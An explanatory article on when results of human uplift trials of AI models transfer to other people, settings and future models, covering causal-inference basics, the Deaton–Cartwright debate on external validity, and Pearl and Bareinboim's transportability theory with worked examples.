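# When results from human studies of today's AI models transfer to future systems

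## What does a human study of an AI model measure?

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people achieve. Researchers randomly choose which participants may use the system, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the two groups' results. Such studies have been done in software development, legal work, customer service, education and biology. Governments and AI companies increasingly use them when deciding how to release or regulate a model.

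The term "uplift" is slightly misleading because it suggests a gain, and access to AI does not always help. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) cites a trial by the research organization METR in which experienced programmers did not do better with AI tools. Institutions also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to the help a model might give to people planning serious harm, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. A broad sense, any effect of AI access on people, whether positive or negative, best suits the question of transfer.

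The source is the situation in which a study was done, including the place, the people and the model. The target is the situation to which someone later wants to apply the result, such as one with a newer model or people in another profession.

### Random assignment and the average effect

In a hypothetical study, six analysts each write a short report, which a grader marks out of 100. Each analyst has either a chatbot or only a search engine. Each has two potential outcomes: the mark they would get with the chatbot and the mark they would get without it. The chatbot's effect on that analyst is the difference between the two marks.

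| Analyst | Experience | Mark with search engine | Mark with chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Novice | 39 | 60 | +21 |
| B | Novice | 30 | 48 | +18 |
| C | Novice | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| D | Experienced | 69 | 72 | +3 |
| E | Experienced | 81 | 78 | −3 |
| F | Experienced | 78 | 72 | −6 |
| Mean | | 57 | 65 | +8 |

The average effect is 8 points. No researcher could fill in this whole table, because each analyst writes the report either with the chatbot or without it, so half of the twelve marks are never observed. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" (Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*).

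Random assignment lets a study estimate the average effect, though not the effect on any single person. There are twenty ways to pick three of the six analysts to use the chatbot. If A, C and E are picked, their mean mark is 66 and the other three average 59, so the estimate is 7. If B, D and F are picked instead, the estimate is 9. These two estimates average 8, and so does each of the other nine pairs of draws in which the groups swap places, so the average over all twenty draws equals the true average effect. A single draw can still be far off. If the three novices get the chatbot, the estimate is −20. Larger samples make such lopsided draws rare.

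The average gain of 8 points also combines an 18-point gain for novices with a 2-point loss for experienced analysts. Experience is therefore an effect modifier, a feature with which the size or direction of the effect varies. In an office with one novice for every three experienced analysts, the same chatbot would raise the average mark by only 3 points, so the figure of 8 would mislead the office's manager even though the randomization was sound.

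### An effect is always a contrast

The 8 points are the difference between using the new chatbot and using the search engine. Suppose the same six people would average 62 with last year's chatbot. Compared with that, the same new chatbot adds only 3 points. What people have in place of the studied AI is called the comparator, and a result means little unless readers know what it was. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to tools of that sort. Some studies give the comparison group a basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software.

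*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial that shows how detailed a comparison condition can be. One group had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), training in their use, and the internet. The other group had the internet with all known LLM tools blocked, including the AI summaries that search engines display. This second group could read discussion forums but could not post on them, send email, or use messaging apps. The trial therefore compares LLMs plus training with an internet that many people no longer have, because ordinary search now includes AI answers.

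The choice of outcome matters as much, because the same experiment can support different answers to whether AI "helps" young programmers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials in education, describes a 2023 experiment in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some of them with OpenAI's Codex. The Codex group outperformed the comparison group by 1.67 standard deviations while using the tool, a very large difference. On a test without it immediately afterwards, the difference was −0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

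Gipiškis and colleagues turn these points into a template for a well-scoped claim, which names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparator, the period, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. They think a claim that does not fit the template probably overreaches. The template deliberately refers to assignment to AI access, because an analyst who has the chatbot but ignores it still counts in the chatbot group.

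### Internal, construct and external validity

Methodologists distinguish several kinds of validity, each covering a different way a causal conclusion can fail. Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the difference between the groups in the study. Random assignment secures it in principle, but AI trials have particular weaknesses. Participants in the comparison group can open a chatbot on their own phones, whereas patients in a drug trial can seldom get the drug themselves. Participants may also share what they learned from the AI, and the provider may change the model partway through the trial.

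Construct validity concerns the labels that researchers put on what they did and measured. *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) gives the example of a hospital in Montreal where nurses gave surgical patients a tour and some basic facts about their operation, which the researchers thought of as "patient education". If the facts helped and the tour did nothing, that label is too broad. The biology trial raises the same issue, because its LLM group received both the models and training. Any effect is an effect of the two together, and crediting it to the models alone requires further argument. Outcomes can be mislabeled too. For the young programmers, a high score with Codex is good evidence of output but poor evidence of skill.

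External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The psychologist Donald Campbell raised this question in 1957. *From Local to Global* (2019) proposes measuring external validity by the error in predicting an effect in a population outside the existing evidence, which may be large. Athey and Imbens note that experiments on people normally require consent, and that those who consent may differ from those who decline. They think most concerns about external validity arise because effects vary between people and places.

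Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, put these errors into one equation, which in words is:

*estimate in the study = effect in the target + assignment bias + heterogeneity bias + sample selection bias + variable selection bias*

Assignment bias arises when the treated people would have done better or worse than the comparison group even without the treatment. Heterogeneity bias arises when the treatment affects them differently than it would affect the comparison group. Randomization makes both biases zero on average. Sample selection bias is the difference between the effect on the people studied and the effect on the people of interest. For the office with few novices, it is 8 − 3 = 5 points. Variable selection bias arises when the treatment or outcome studied differs from the one that matters, as when the office buys a different chatbot from the one in the study.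 Better randomization does not reduce sample selection bias or variable selection bias, and Findley and colleagues see no general reason to expect these two biases to be smaller than the errors that randomization removes.

### What can differ between source and target

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described every experiment by four elements: units, treatments, observations and settings. He wanted to distinguish the instances researchers collect data on, the domain they ask about, and the cases outside anything they observed. Shadish, Cook and Campbell adopted the four elements, but usually called units "persons" and observations "outcomes". The four elements can serve as a checklist for the biology trial.

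| Element | In the biology trial | In a possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Novices | Graduate students who use chatbots daily |
| Treatments | Mid-2025 LLMs with training, against an internet without LLMs | A later model that carries out tasks itself, against a free older model |
| Outcomes | Performance on the study's tasks | Completion of a whole research project |
| Settings | Scheduled four-hour laboratory sessions, five days a week | A working laboratory with colleagues to consult |

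The target of a transfer can be as narrow as the source. Shadish, Cook and Campbell imagine a reader who knows how a preschool programme in Memphis affected the reading scores of poor African American children in the 1980s. The reader wants to know whether a partly similar programme would now improve the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. The Dallas case is no broader than the Memphis one, but the programme, children, outcome, place and time all differ.

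Random selection, which means drawing participants by chance from the target population, would deal with differences between people. It is separate from random assignment, and few experiments do both. Treatments can hardly ever be selected at random, because nobody has a complete list of them to draw from. Shadish, Cook and Campbell observe that this is most obvious where people are developing new treatments quickly, as in AIDS research. The same problem applies equally to AI models that do not exist yet.

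Cronbach treated time as part of the other elements, for instance as the historical context of the setting. Findley and colleagues list time and mechanisms, the processes through which a treatment works, as separate elements. They argue that anyone who leaves time out assumes that effects and the makeup of the population stay constant. They also warn that differences can interact, so a result might hold when only the date or only the outcome measure changes, but fail when both do. In AI, everything listed in the table can change within a year.

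### Today's users, practised users and later models

An ordinary short trial estimates how well people do with a model now. How well they will do with it after years of practice and how well they will do with its successors are separate quantities.

For the effect of practice, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, provide exact definitions. Their immediate effect compares people who receive assistance for the first time with people who have never had it. The habituation effect compares people who have had it all along with people who are getting it for the first time, at the same moment. The two add up to the global effect, constant assistance against none:

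*global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect*

Suppose the analysts' 8 points came from their first day with the chatbot. If they learn over time which tasks suit it, habituation might add 5 points, for a global effect of 13. If they stop checking its mistakes, habituation might subtract 6, for a global effect of 2. A one-day trial cannot show which will happen. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who had the tool and lost it with people who never had it. The young programmers' test without Codex makes this kind of comparison. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour at all.

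Their definitions assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial. Researchers can often keep it fixed for a few weeks, but mostly not for years, because providers replace their models within months and people build up practice with a series of models. Forecasts for a successor therefore involve at least three unknowns: what the new model can do, how skilled its users will be, and what they would otherwise have used. More generally, Findley and colleagues state that nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study.

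### What the researchers who run these studies report

Readers of uplift studies often want a forecast of how future AI systems will affect what people can do. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Nine of these had been published, four were under review, and the teams behind the other three did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies, and seven studies examined misuse in some way. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and most teams recruited people who were easy to reach.

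Paskov and colleagues conclude that an uplift study measures a "point-in-time" effect of one model, for one population on one task, although decision-makers use it for longer-term questions. They interviewed 16 researchers, mostly American and academic, with only one from an AI company. One interviewee said that how well people use AI for a task at the time of a study is frequently conflated with what will happen if a company launches the model and people then become much better at using AI over several years, which is often the question in safety work. Another said that the same group of people, studied again six months later, would perform differently because they would know LLMs better. The interviews show which problems practitioners run into but cannot show how large the resulting errors are.

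Repeating a human study whenever a new model appears is harder than rerunning a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers routinely put to any model at modest cost. One interviewee explained that a reviewer who asks for results on another model is asking the team to recruit a new group of participants. The earlier participants have already practised the tasks, and new ones arrive with more experience of AI and better alternatives to the model being tested. A second study therefore changes the users and the comparator as well as the model, so researchers cannot tell from the difference in results alone how much the new model contributed.

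Small samples also make it hard to compare models. If a study splits 110 people evenly into two groups, the 95% confidence interval around its estimate extends roughly 0.37 standard deviations to either side. For the difference between two such studies, the interval extends about 0.53 standard deviations to either side, so researchers could easily miss a moderate improvement from one model to the next.

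*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run of its protocol with volunteers, that seeking statistical power makes no sense in uplift studies and that they should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. Such descriptions can help explain why an effect arose, which anyone applying a result to another model needs to know. But they do not measure the size of the effect, which a company or regulator needs when a decision depends on whether a model's help exceeds some threshold.

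## Why can a sound trial mislead when its result is used elsewhere?

Researchers in medicine and development economics were arguing about how widely a trial's results apply long before anyone ran trials of chatbots. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out the sceptical case in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, published in *Social Science & Medicine* in 2018. They object to the habit of treating a trial's average effect as a fixed property of the treatment that will hold in other places, though they do not oppose randomized trials themselves.

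### What randomization secures

Random assignment makes an estimate right on average over many imagined repetitions of the trial, but any single estimate can be far off. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) start their argument from this fact. Their reply, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, gives the example of an archer who is unbiased but never hits the target, because half the shots miss by two feet to the right and half by two feet to the left.

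Even the average over all those repetitions describes only the people in the trial. They are seldom a random sample of any population, and most often are people who were available and agreed to take part. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that a trial yields, at best, an unbiased average for its own sample, and that applying this average to other people requires a further argument, even if the sample came from among them.

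Some commentators disputed the article's claims about randomization itself. The statistician Stephen Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, thought it repeated invalid criticisms, but much preferred its part on generalization. Guido Imbens (2018), in his *Comments On* the article, was "more sanguine" about current practice. He saw the spread of experiments as part of a "credibility revolution" that began in the late 1980s, when economists started to pay closer attention to how their data could identify a causal effect, and he worried that the article might undo some of that progress. Deaton and Cartwright answered that ranking studies by their design puts method before substance, and that a strict design often produces a credible estimate of something other than what researchers set out to measure. Even someone who accepts Imbens's case for experiments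 still needs a reason to think that a particular estimate applies elsewhere.

### Supporting factors

A television left on can burn a house down, but only if the wiring is faulty and something flammable is nearby. Deaton and Cartwright call such conditions support factors. These are the effect modifiers of the previous section, and in the extreme case the treatment does nothing without them. The effect on each person depends on that person's support factors, so the average effect is the same in two populations only if these factors have the same average net influence in both.

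Suppose a government pays parents to take their children to a clinic, and the payments raise a child's health score by 10 points if the family lives near a working clinic but have no effect otherwise. In the district where researchers run the trial, 80% of families live near one, so the average gain is 8 points. In the next district only 20% do, so the same payments would raise the average by 2. But the trial average would also be 8 if every family gained 8 points whether or not it lived near a clinic, and then the next district would gain 8 as well. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the average alone. They could compare families near a clinic with families far from one, provided that they thought of clinics in advance and recruited enough families of both kinds.

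Recording more characteristics does not always solve the problem, because the supporting factors needed in another place may be entirely different. Deaton and Cartwright point out that pressing a lever toasts bread in a toaster but not in a car, although levers obey the same principle in both. Social arrangements can differ just as much. An incentive that works by offering people personal advancement is useless in a country where the political system fixes everyone's position.

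Repeated success is weaker evidence than it looks when we don't know why the result occurs. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects food every morning because the farmer has always brought it, until on Christmas morning he wrings its neck. A randomized trial of the farmer's visits would have supported the chicken's forecast, but the chicken didn't understand why the farmer fed it. By contrast, we have good explanations for why conditional cash transfers, which pay families to send children to school or have them vaccinated, have worked in many countries. People like money, most parents do not strongly object to schooling or vaccination, and many countries have adequate schools and clinics. Each of these reasons can be checked in a new country before anyone spends money there.

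A trial shows that a treatment "worked somewhere", as Deaton and Cartwright put it, which is different from showing that "It will work here". Using a result about particular people to predict what will happen to others requires at least two more premises: that the treatment can work by the same process in the new place, and that enough people there have the supporting factors. A larger or more careful trial gives stronger evidence that the treatment worked for the people in it, but adds no support for either premise.

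A trial with a perfect random sample can still mislead if widespread use of the treatment changes the conditions on which its effect depends. Suppose a trial shows that a new way of using fertilizer raises cocoa farmers' yields and incomes. If every cocoa farmer adopts it, the price of cocoa falls, and because people buy only a little more cocoa when it is cheaper, farmers as a group end up poorer. The effect on income reverses, even though the trial measured it correctly for a few farmers selling at the old price.

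### Judgement or formal assumptions?

If a trial cannot supply these premises, people have to supply them. In *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg accept that decisions about other settings remain "inherently subjective", however large the samples. They want experimental research to make room for "structured speculation" about where a result will hold. This is useful because later trials can test a forecast that researchers have stated openly.

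The economist Sean Muller (2014) had already argued that extrapolating a trial requires the same kind of assumptions as estimating an effect without an experiment, so it makes little sense to demand rigour for the original estimate and leave its wider use to personal judgement. Deaton and Cartwright also reject the word "subjective". People constantly apply results from the natural sciences in new settings, and a web of experiments, observations and theory makes this reasonable. Both camps want the reasons for a transfer stated openly, but they disagree about whether those reasons can amount to more than one person's informed opinion.

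Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal diagrams, thinks Deaton and Cartwright overlooked a solution. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), he agrees with them that trials do not deserve supremacy, but objects that they offer no language for combining a trial's results with existing knowledge. He and Elias Bareinboim had already developed one. Researchers draw their causal assumptions as a diagram, mark where two populations may differ, and work out whether the effect in the target population can be derived.

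Deaton and Cartwright cited this work and remarked, following Muller, that it leads back to the situation trials exist to avoid, in which researchers must start from a correct account of the causal structure. Pearl replies that the assumptions needed to apply a result elsewhere are easier to defend than the ones trials avoid. Researchers may not know why patients choose one drug over another, which is the problem randomization solves, but they usually know a good deal about how they recruited people for a trial because they partly controlled the recruitment. He adds that the theory is complete, meaning that if an effect can't be derived with it from a given set of assumptions, no other method can derive that effect from the same assumptions.

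Pearl's point is convincing for differences that come from recruitment. It helps less when source and target differ in institutions, prices or dates, which researchers don't control and may not understand. Deaton and Cartwright observe in their reply that when researchers leave a variable unmarked in a diagram, they are also assuming that it behaves the same way in both populations. They recommend the method but caution that it excludes causes that act on each other simultaneously, like supply, demand and price. The theorems establish which facts would have to hold, but researchers still need evidence from outside the trial to find out whether those facts do hold.

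### How far have results travelled?

People who use trial results often don't check whether an effect will hold in a new setting. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, has ranked ways of getting children into school by the extra years of education that 100 dollars buys. The figure was 11.91 years for deworming in Kenya, 0.17 for scholarships in Ghana and 0.01 for cash transfers in Mexico. Deaton and Cartwright note that J-PAL's manual for such calculations gives detailed instructions for adjusting costs for local prices and exchange rates, but treats the size of the effect as safe to carry over unchanged.

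The evidence gives little support for that assumption. The economist Eva Vivalt collected results from many development trials, and Deaton and Cartwright cite her list of 29 estimates of how conditional cash transfers affect school attendance. All but four are positive, but the estimates range from −8 to +38 percentage points. Chance errors in the individual studies account for some of that spread, so the true effects must vary less than the estimates. Still, the list gives a minister some reassurance that transfers raise attendance, but none that they are worth the money. Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments typically had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

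That last pattern could arise simply because governments and NGOs may choose different programmes and places. A trial in Kenya tested this directly, with an NGO running a programme in some schools and the government running it in others. The programme used contract teachers, who are extra teachers whom schools hire on short-term contracts. They had raised test scores in earlier trials in western Kenya and India. In *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2012) studied the first phase of the government programme to extend the idea to all eight Kenyan provinces. The sample was 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*.

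Contract teachers raised test scores in a wide range of settings when the NGO ran the programme, but had no effect when the government ran it. *Scaling Up What Works* traces the contrast to implementation problems and to political forces triggered by the expansion. Both arms ran in the same country and years, with the same programme on paper, so differences in these cannot explain the gap. The earlier trials had measured what contract teachers achieve when a capable organisation manages them, but readers had taken the result to apply to contract teachers in general.

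Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) measures the error in extrapolating one treatment's effect, using trials from an unusually large number of places. The company Opower mails households a report with energy-saving tips and a comparison of their consumption with their neighbours'. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomized trials with 58 American utilities and 8.6 million households. Allcott used data from the first ten sites, which covered 508,000 households across the country, to predict the average effect in the next 101 sites, adjusting for measured differences between households.

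The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports put the programme's savings at around 2%, so the error was between a fifth and a third of the expected effect. For a national programme, Allcott values it at 560 to 920 million dollars' worth of electricity. None of the ten trials had gone wrong. The early sites differed from the later ones in ways that also affected the result:

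- Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly.
- Utilities began with the households that used the most energy, where there was more to save, and later extended the programme to others.
- Utilities owned by private investors mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, and its effects were smaller among their customers.

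Allcott calls this site selection bias. A utility may reasonably start a programme where it is likely to do most good, but the early results then make the programme look more effective than it would be elsewhere. More trials do not necessarily remove the bias, because the sites that join may still differ from those that do not. Allcott doubts that an unbiased national prediction is possible even with all 111 results. The bias can also make a programme look less effective than it would be elsewhere, because an organisation keen to test new ideas may already have several good programmes, which leaves less for another one to add.

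In the 1990s, two large trials tested surgery to clear hardened arteries in the neck. They admitted only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the operation and low death rates. The results were favourable, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Later research, described by Allcott, showed that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been better for some patients there.

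### A distant trial or a local comparison?

Someone who distrusts a trial from elsewhere can instead compare people in the target setting who already have the treatment with people there who do not. This avoids differences between places, but the two groups may differ in other ways, a problem called confounding that randomization solves. Leaving aside chance errors, which affect both methods, the choice depends on which is typically larger, the difference in the effect between the two places or the distortion from confounding in the local comparison. If the effect usually differs by 6 points from place to place and confounding distorts the local estimate by 4, the local estimate is the better guide, but if confounding distorts it by 10, the distant trial is better.

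The development economists Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur have argued that effects in their field vary so much between settings that a non-experimental estimate from the site itself is often preferable to a trial run elsewhere. In the Opower data, however, Allcott found that trials at other sites were more informative than non-experimental estimates from the site itself, despite the selection bias. Both can be right because Opower sent much the same letter to households in one country, and its effects varied by only fractions of a percentage point, whereas school attendance programmes in different countries depend on different schools, laws and family incomes. Neither kind of evidence is therefore better in every case.

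When a randomized trial and a local non-experimental comparison disagree, the local comparison may be confounded, or both may be roughly right about different groups of people. In a famous 1986 study by Robert LaLonde, results from a randomized trial of job training conflicted with earlier non-experimental ones. Economists concluded that the non-experimental results were confounded and spent years trying to make them match the trial's. Deaton and Cartwright think the second explanation is just as likely.

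### Which objections are about trials?

Most of the objections to using trial results elsewhere apply to any evidence from a different setting. The results of an observational study in Kenya depend on Kenyan supporting factors as much as a trial's do, and Deaton and Cartwright say that simple extrapolation fails for experimental and observational work alike. Subramanian, Kim and Christakis, in *The “average” treatment effect*, criticize trials because an average hides who gains and who loses, but they add that this problem matters even more for observational data.

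A few objections apply to trials in particular. A trial needs a willing host, consenting participants, competent staff and a place where people accept allocating a benefit by lot, and each requirement narrows the range of places and people. Trials are also temporary. In the American income tax experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, participants who faced a high tax rate for a limited time had a reason to take time off and earn the money later. They would not have had that reason under a permanent tax. An outside agency with a large budget may also change a village more than the treatment it came to test does.

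Observational studies only partly avoid these problems. Allcott points out that the places with good enough records for careful non-experimental work may also be unusual. Short trials do not always mislead, however. In a large American experiment on health insurance, the evidence suggested that short-run and long-run responses were much alike.

Deaton and Cartwright also argue that trials reveal little about why a treatment works, which is what someone in another place most needs to know. This criticism is fair for a trial that compares one treatment with one alternative and reports a single average, but not for every trial. The Kenyan researchers suspected that the organisation in charge might matter, varied it, and learned that it did. Researchers can also choose their locations with other places in mind. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues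 show how to pick a few sites so that the results are as useful as possible for policy across a wider range of settings.

Several of these failures can also occur in studies of AI. Volunteers and organisations that agree to test a new model early may be more enthusiastic or more capable than those that adopt it later, as the first utilities were. A research team that trains participants and solves their technical problems is more like the Kenyan NGO than an ordinary employer. The alternatives available to the comparison group can also differ. An anti-poverty programme that had succeeded in several countries showed no effect in a trial in South India, where the comparison group could get much the same benefits from other sources. Similarly, people without the studied model may soon have a similar one for free. A freelancer who writes faster with AI may earn more until competitors do the same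 and prices fall, as with cocoa. The local comparison, however, is unavailable for a model that nobody in the target has used yet. Opower's trials were also easier to extrapolate from because the treatment stayed much the same from the first site to the last.

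## How can a causal diagram show whether a result transfers?

Writers on external validity have mostly listed threats, meaning ways that applying a study's result elsewhere can go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, looked instead for "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify a transfer if true. They suspect that threats are more popular because citing them looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack. An effect is transportable if a trial in the source and observations in the target would be enough to calculate the effect in the target. Researchers can check this before collecting any data by using the marked diagrams that Pearl recommended in his reply to Deaton and Cartwright.

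### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. For the analysts with their chatbot and search engine, the graph might contain experience (Z), whether an analyst uses the chatbot (X) and the mark for the report (Y). Outside the study, experience probably affects both who uses chatbots and how good the reports are, so the graph has three arrows:

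experience → chatbot use, experience → mark, chatbot use → mark

Researchers don't need to know how strong these influences are or what mathematical form they take. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an influence rather than just allowing for one. If two variables share a cause that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for new technology, researchers join them with a dashed double-headed arrow.

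P(y | x) is the distribution of marks among people who choose to use the chatbot, while P(y | do(x)) is the distribution if everyone had to use it. The two can be very different. If the three novices in the earlier table chose the chatbot and the three experienced analysts did not, the users would score 20 points lower on average than the others, even though the chatbot raises the average mark by 8.

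The operator do(x) means intervening to set X to x without directly changing anything else. In the graph, this erases every arrow that points to X and keeps the rest. Random assignment removes those arrows in practice, because experience no longer affects who gets the chatbot, so a trial can estimate P(y | do(x)). The average effect is the mean mark under do(chatbot) minus the mean mark under do(search engine).

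### Marking where two populations differ

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra square nodes labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the process behind it, or its background causes, might differ between source and target. For example, S points to experience if the target may have fewer novices, and to the mark if the target's graders may be stricter. P refers to the source and P* to the target, so the unknown quantity is P*(y | do(x)).

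Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, call for an arrow from S wherever a difference might exist, so a missing arrow is again the stronger claim. Researchers who suspect differences everywhere must draw an arrow from S to every variable. The trial then doesn't help them, and they have to study the target from scratch.

A difference that affects only whether people use the chatbot is harmless. For example, people in the target may be much keener on chatbots, so S points to chatbot use, X. Randomization removes the influence of people's own reasons for using the chatbot, so it removes this arrow and all others that point to X.

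### Which variables must researchers measure?

To find out which differences matter, researchers look at the paths between S and Y. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. On the path S → experience → mark, a person's population helps predict their mark only because it helps predict their experience. Among people with the same experience, it no longer helps, so holding experience fixed blocks the path. Holding a common cause of two variables fixed also blocks the path through it.

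When two arrows on a path point to the same variable, that variable blocks the path unless researchers hold it, or one of its effects, fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one coin landed tails, heads on the first means tails on the second.

A set of measured variables Z is S-admissible if Z and X together block every path from S to Y once the arrows into X are removed from the graph. Less formally, if we already know someone's treatment and their values of Z, knowing which population they come from doesn't help us predict their outcome.

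Suppose Z is S-admissible and consists of characteristics that people had before the treatment. The distribution of outcomes in the target is an average over the values of Z, where Σ_z means adding up the terms for every value z:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

The treatment cannot change characteristics that people already had, so P*(z | do(x)) is simply P*(z). Because Z is S-admissible, people with the same treatment and the same z have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, so P*(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | do(x), z). These two substitutions give the transport formula:

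P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial. The second describes the target population, and a survey or personnel records may be enough to estimate it. Demographers have used this kind of weighting, known as standardization, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a condition for when it gives the right answer.

### Three basic cases

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the result of a Los Angeles trial in New York. In their first case, New Yorkers are older, and age affects how people respond to the treatment. S points to age in the diagram. Age is S-admissible, so the formula above applies with z standing for age.

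In the second case nobody measured age, but both cities have data on language skills, which depend on age and affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. The data show that skills differ between the cities. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply acquire their skills earlier, S points to language skills. The path from S to the outcome then runs S → skills ← age → outcome. Two arrows point to skills, so the path is already blocked and the result carries over unchanged:

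P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Adjusting for language skills here would make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment adds 10 points for people over 50 and nothing for anyone else, and that half of each city is over 50, so the average effect is 5 points in both. In Los Angeles, half the people are skilled readers. Of these, 80% are over 50, compared with 20% of the other half, so skilled readers gain 8 points on average and the rest gain 2. In New York, 90% are skilled readers. Weighting the Los Angeles gains by New York's mix gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 points instead of 5. The estimate is too high because a skilled reader in New York is less likely to be over 50 than one in Los Angeles.

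If New Yorkers really are older, however, S points to age. The unadjusted result is then wrong, and weighting by skills generally won't correct it, because skills are only a partial indicator of age. Researchers can't distinguish these situations using data on skills alone, so they need to know how the difference came about. A study of AI at work has the same problem if it records job titles instead of skill, because some firms promote people faster than others.

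The third case concerns a variable that the treatment itself affects, such as a biological marker between a drug and a disease. S points to this marker because it responds differently to the drug in New York. The first step of the derivation still holds, but P*(z | do(x)) no longer equals P*(z). If the treatment and the marker have no hidden common cause, researchers can replace it with P*(z | x), the distribution of the marker among people in New York who already take the drug:

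P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

If they do share a hidden cause, a second experiment in New York that measures only the marker would supply the missing weights.

In an invented chatbot version, Z is whether analysts check the chatbot's answers. In the trial, chatbot users who check average 80 marks and those who don't average 60. Half check, so the mean with the chatbot is 70. If only 20% of chatbot users in the target check, the formula gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64. But Z is S-admissible only if nothing unmeasured affects both checking and marks, and diligence is an obvious candidate. Where checking is rare, those who do it may be unusually diligent, and their marks will then differ from those of the checkers in the trial.

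Researchers can combine these steps in larger diagrams. The formula for Pearl and Bareinboim's most elaborate example uses two quantities from the trial and two from observations in the target, so researchers need not measure two of the other variables. By combining several trials, they can sometimes calculate an effect that no single trial would have given them. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, contrasts this with conventional meta-analysis, which he criticizes for averaging dissimilar studies to draw conclusions about a target that differs from all of them.

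### When transfer is impossible

The smallest diagram that rules out a transfer has only two measured variables, a treatment and an outcome. The treatment affects the outcome, a hidden cause affects both, and S points to the outcome. No measured variable can block the direct arrow from S to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no other method works either, by constructing two imaginary worlds that match on everything researchers could observe but differ in the effect.

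The proof uses abstract yes-or-no variables, but we can retell it with chatbots. Half of people prefer to work with a chatbot and half without one. Nobody records these preferences, and people normally work the way they prefer. Two possible worlds are identical in the source, so no trial there can tell them apart. In the target, people in the first world succeed at a task only when they work the way they prefer, while people in the second always succeed. When people choose for themselves, everyone in the target succeeds in both worlds. But if an employer makes everyone use the chatbot, half of them succeed in the first world and all of them in the second. The source trials and the observations of people choosing for themselves in the target are the same in both worlds, so no calculation from them can correctly predict the result of the employer's rule in both.

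The transfer fails here because the diagram has both a hidden cause and an arrow from S. Researchers could ignore the trial and compare users with non-users in the target if there were no hidden cause, or use the trial's result unchanged if there were no arrow from S. When an AI system is new to the target, there are no users there to compare, so an unexplained difference in how outcomes arise is enough alone to prevent the transfer of P(y | do(x)). Explaining the difference helps. If marks differ because graders are stricter, and researchers can measure strictness, they can draw the arrow from S to strictness instead of to the mark, and block that path.

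### What does completeness promise?

Researchers use three rules, called the do-calculus, to rewrite expressions containing do(x). Depending on the graph, they can drop an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention. The first rule justified replacing P* with P in the transport formula, where S was the dropped observation. The completeness that Pearl invoked against Deaton and Cartwright rests on work by Bareinboim and Pearl. Their algorithm finds a transport formula whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. They also prove that the three rules, together with ordinary probability, are enough to derive every such formula.

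These guarantees depend on the diagram being correct. If researchers leave out a real difference between the source and the target, the algorithm may return a wrong formula without warning. The theorems also assume that the source and target distributions are known exactly, but a real trial may have only a few participants for some values of z.

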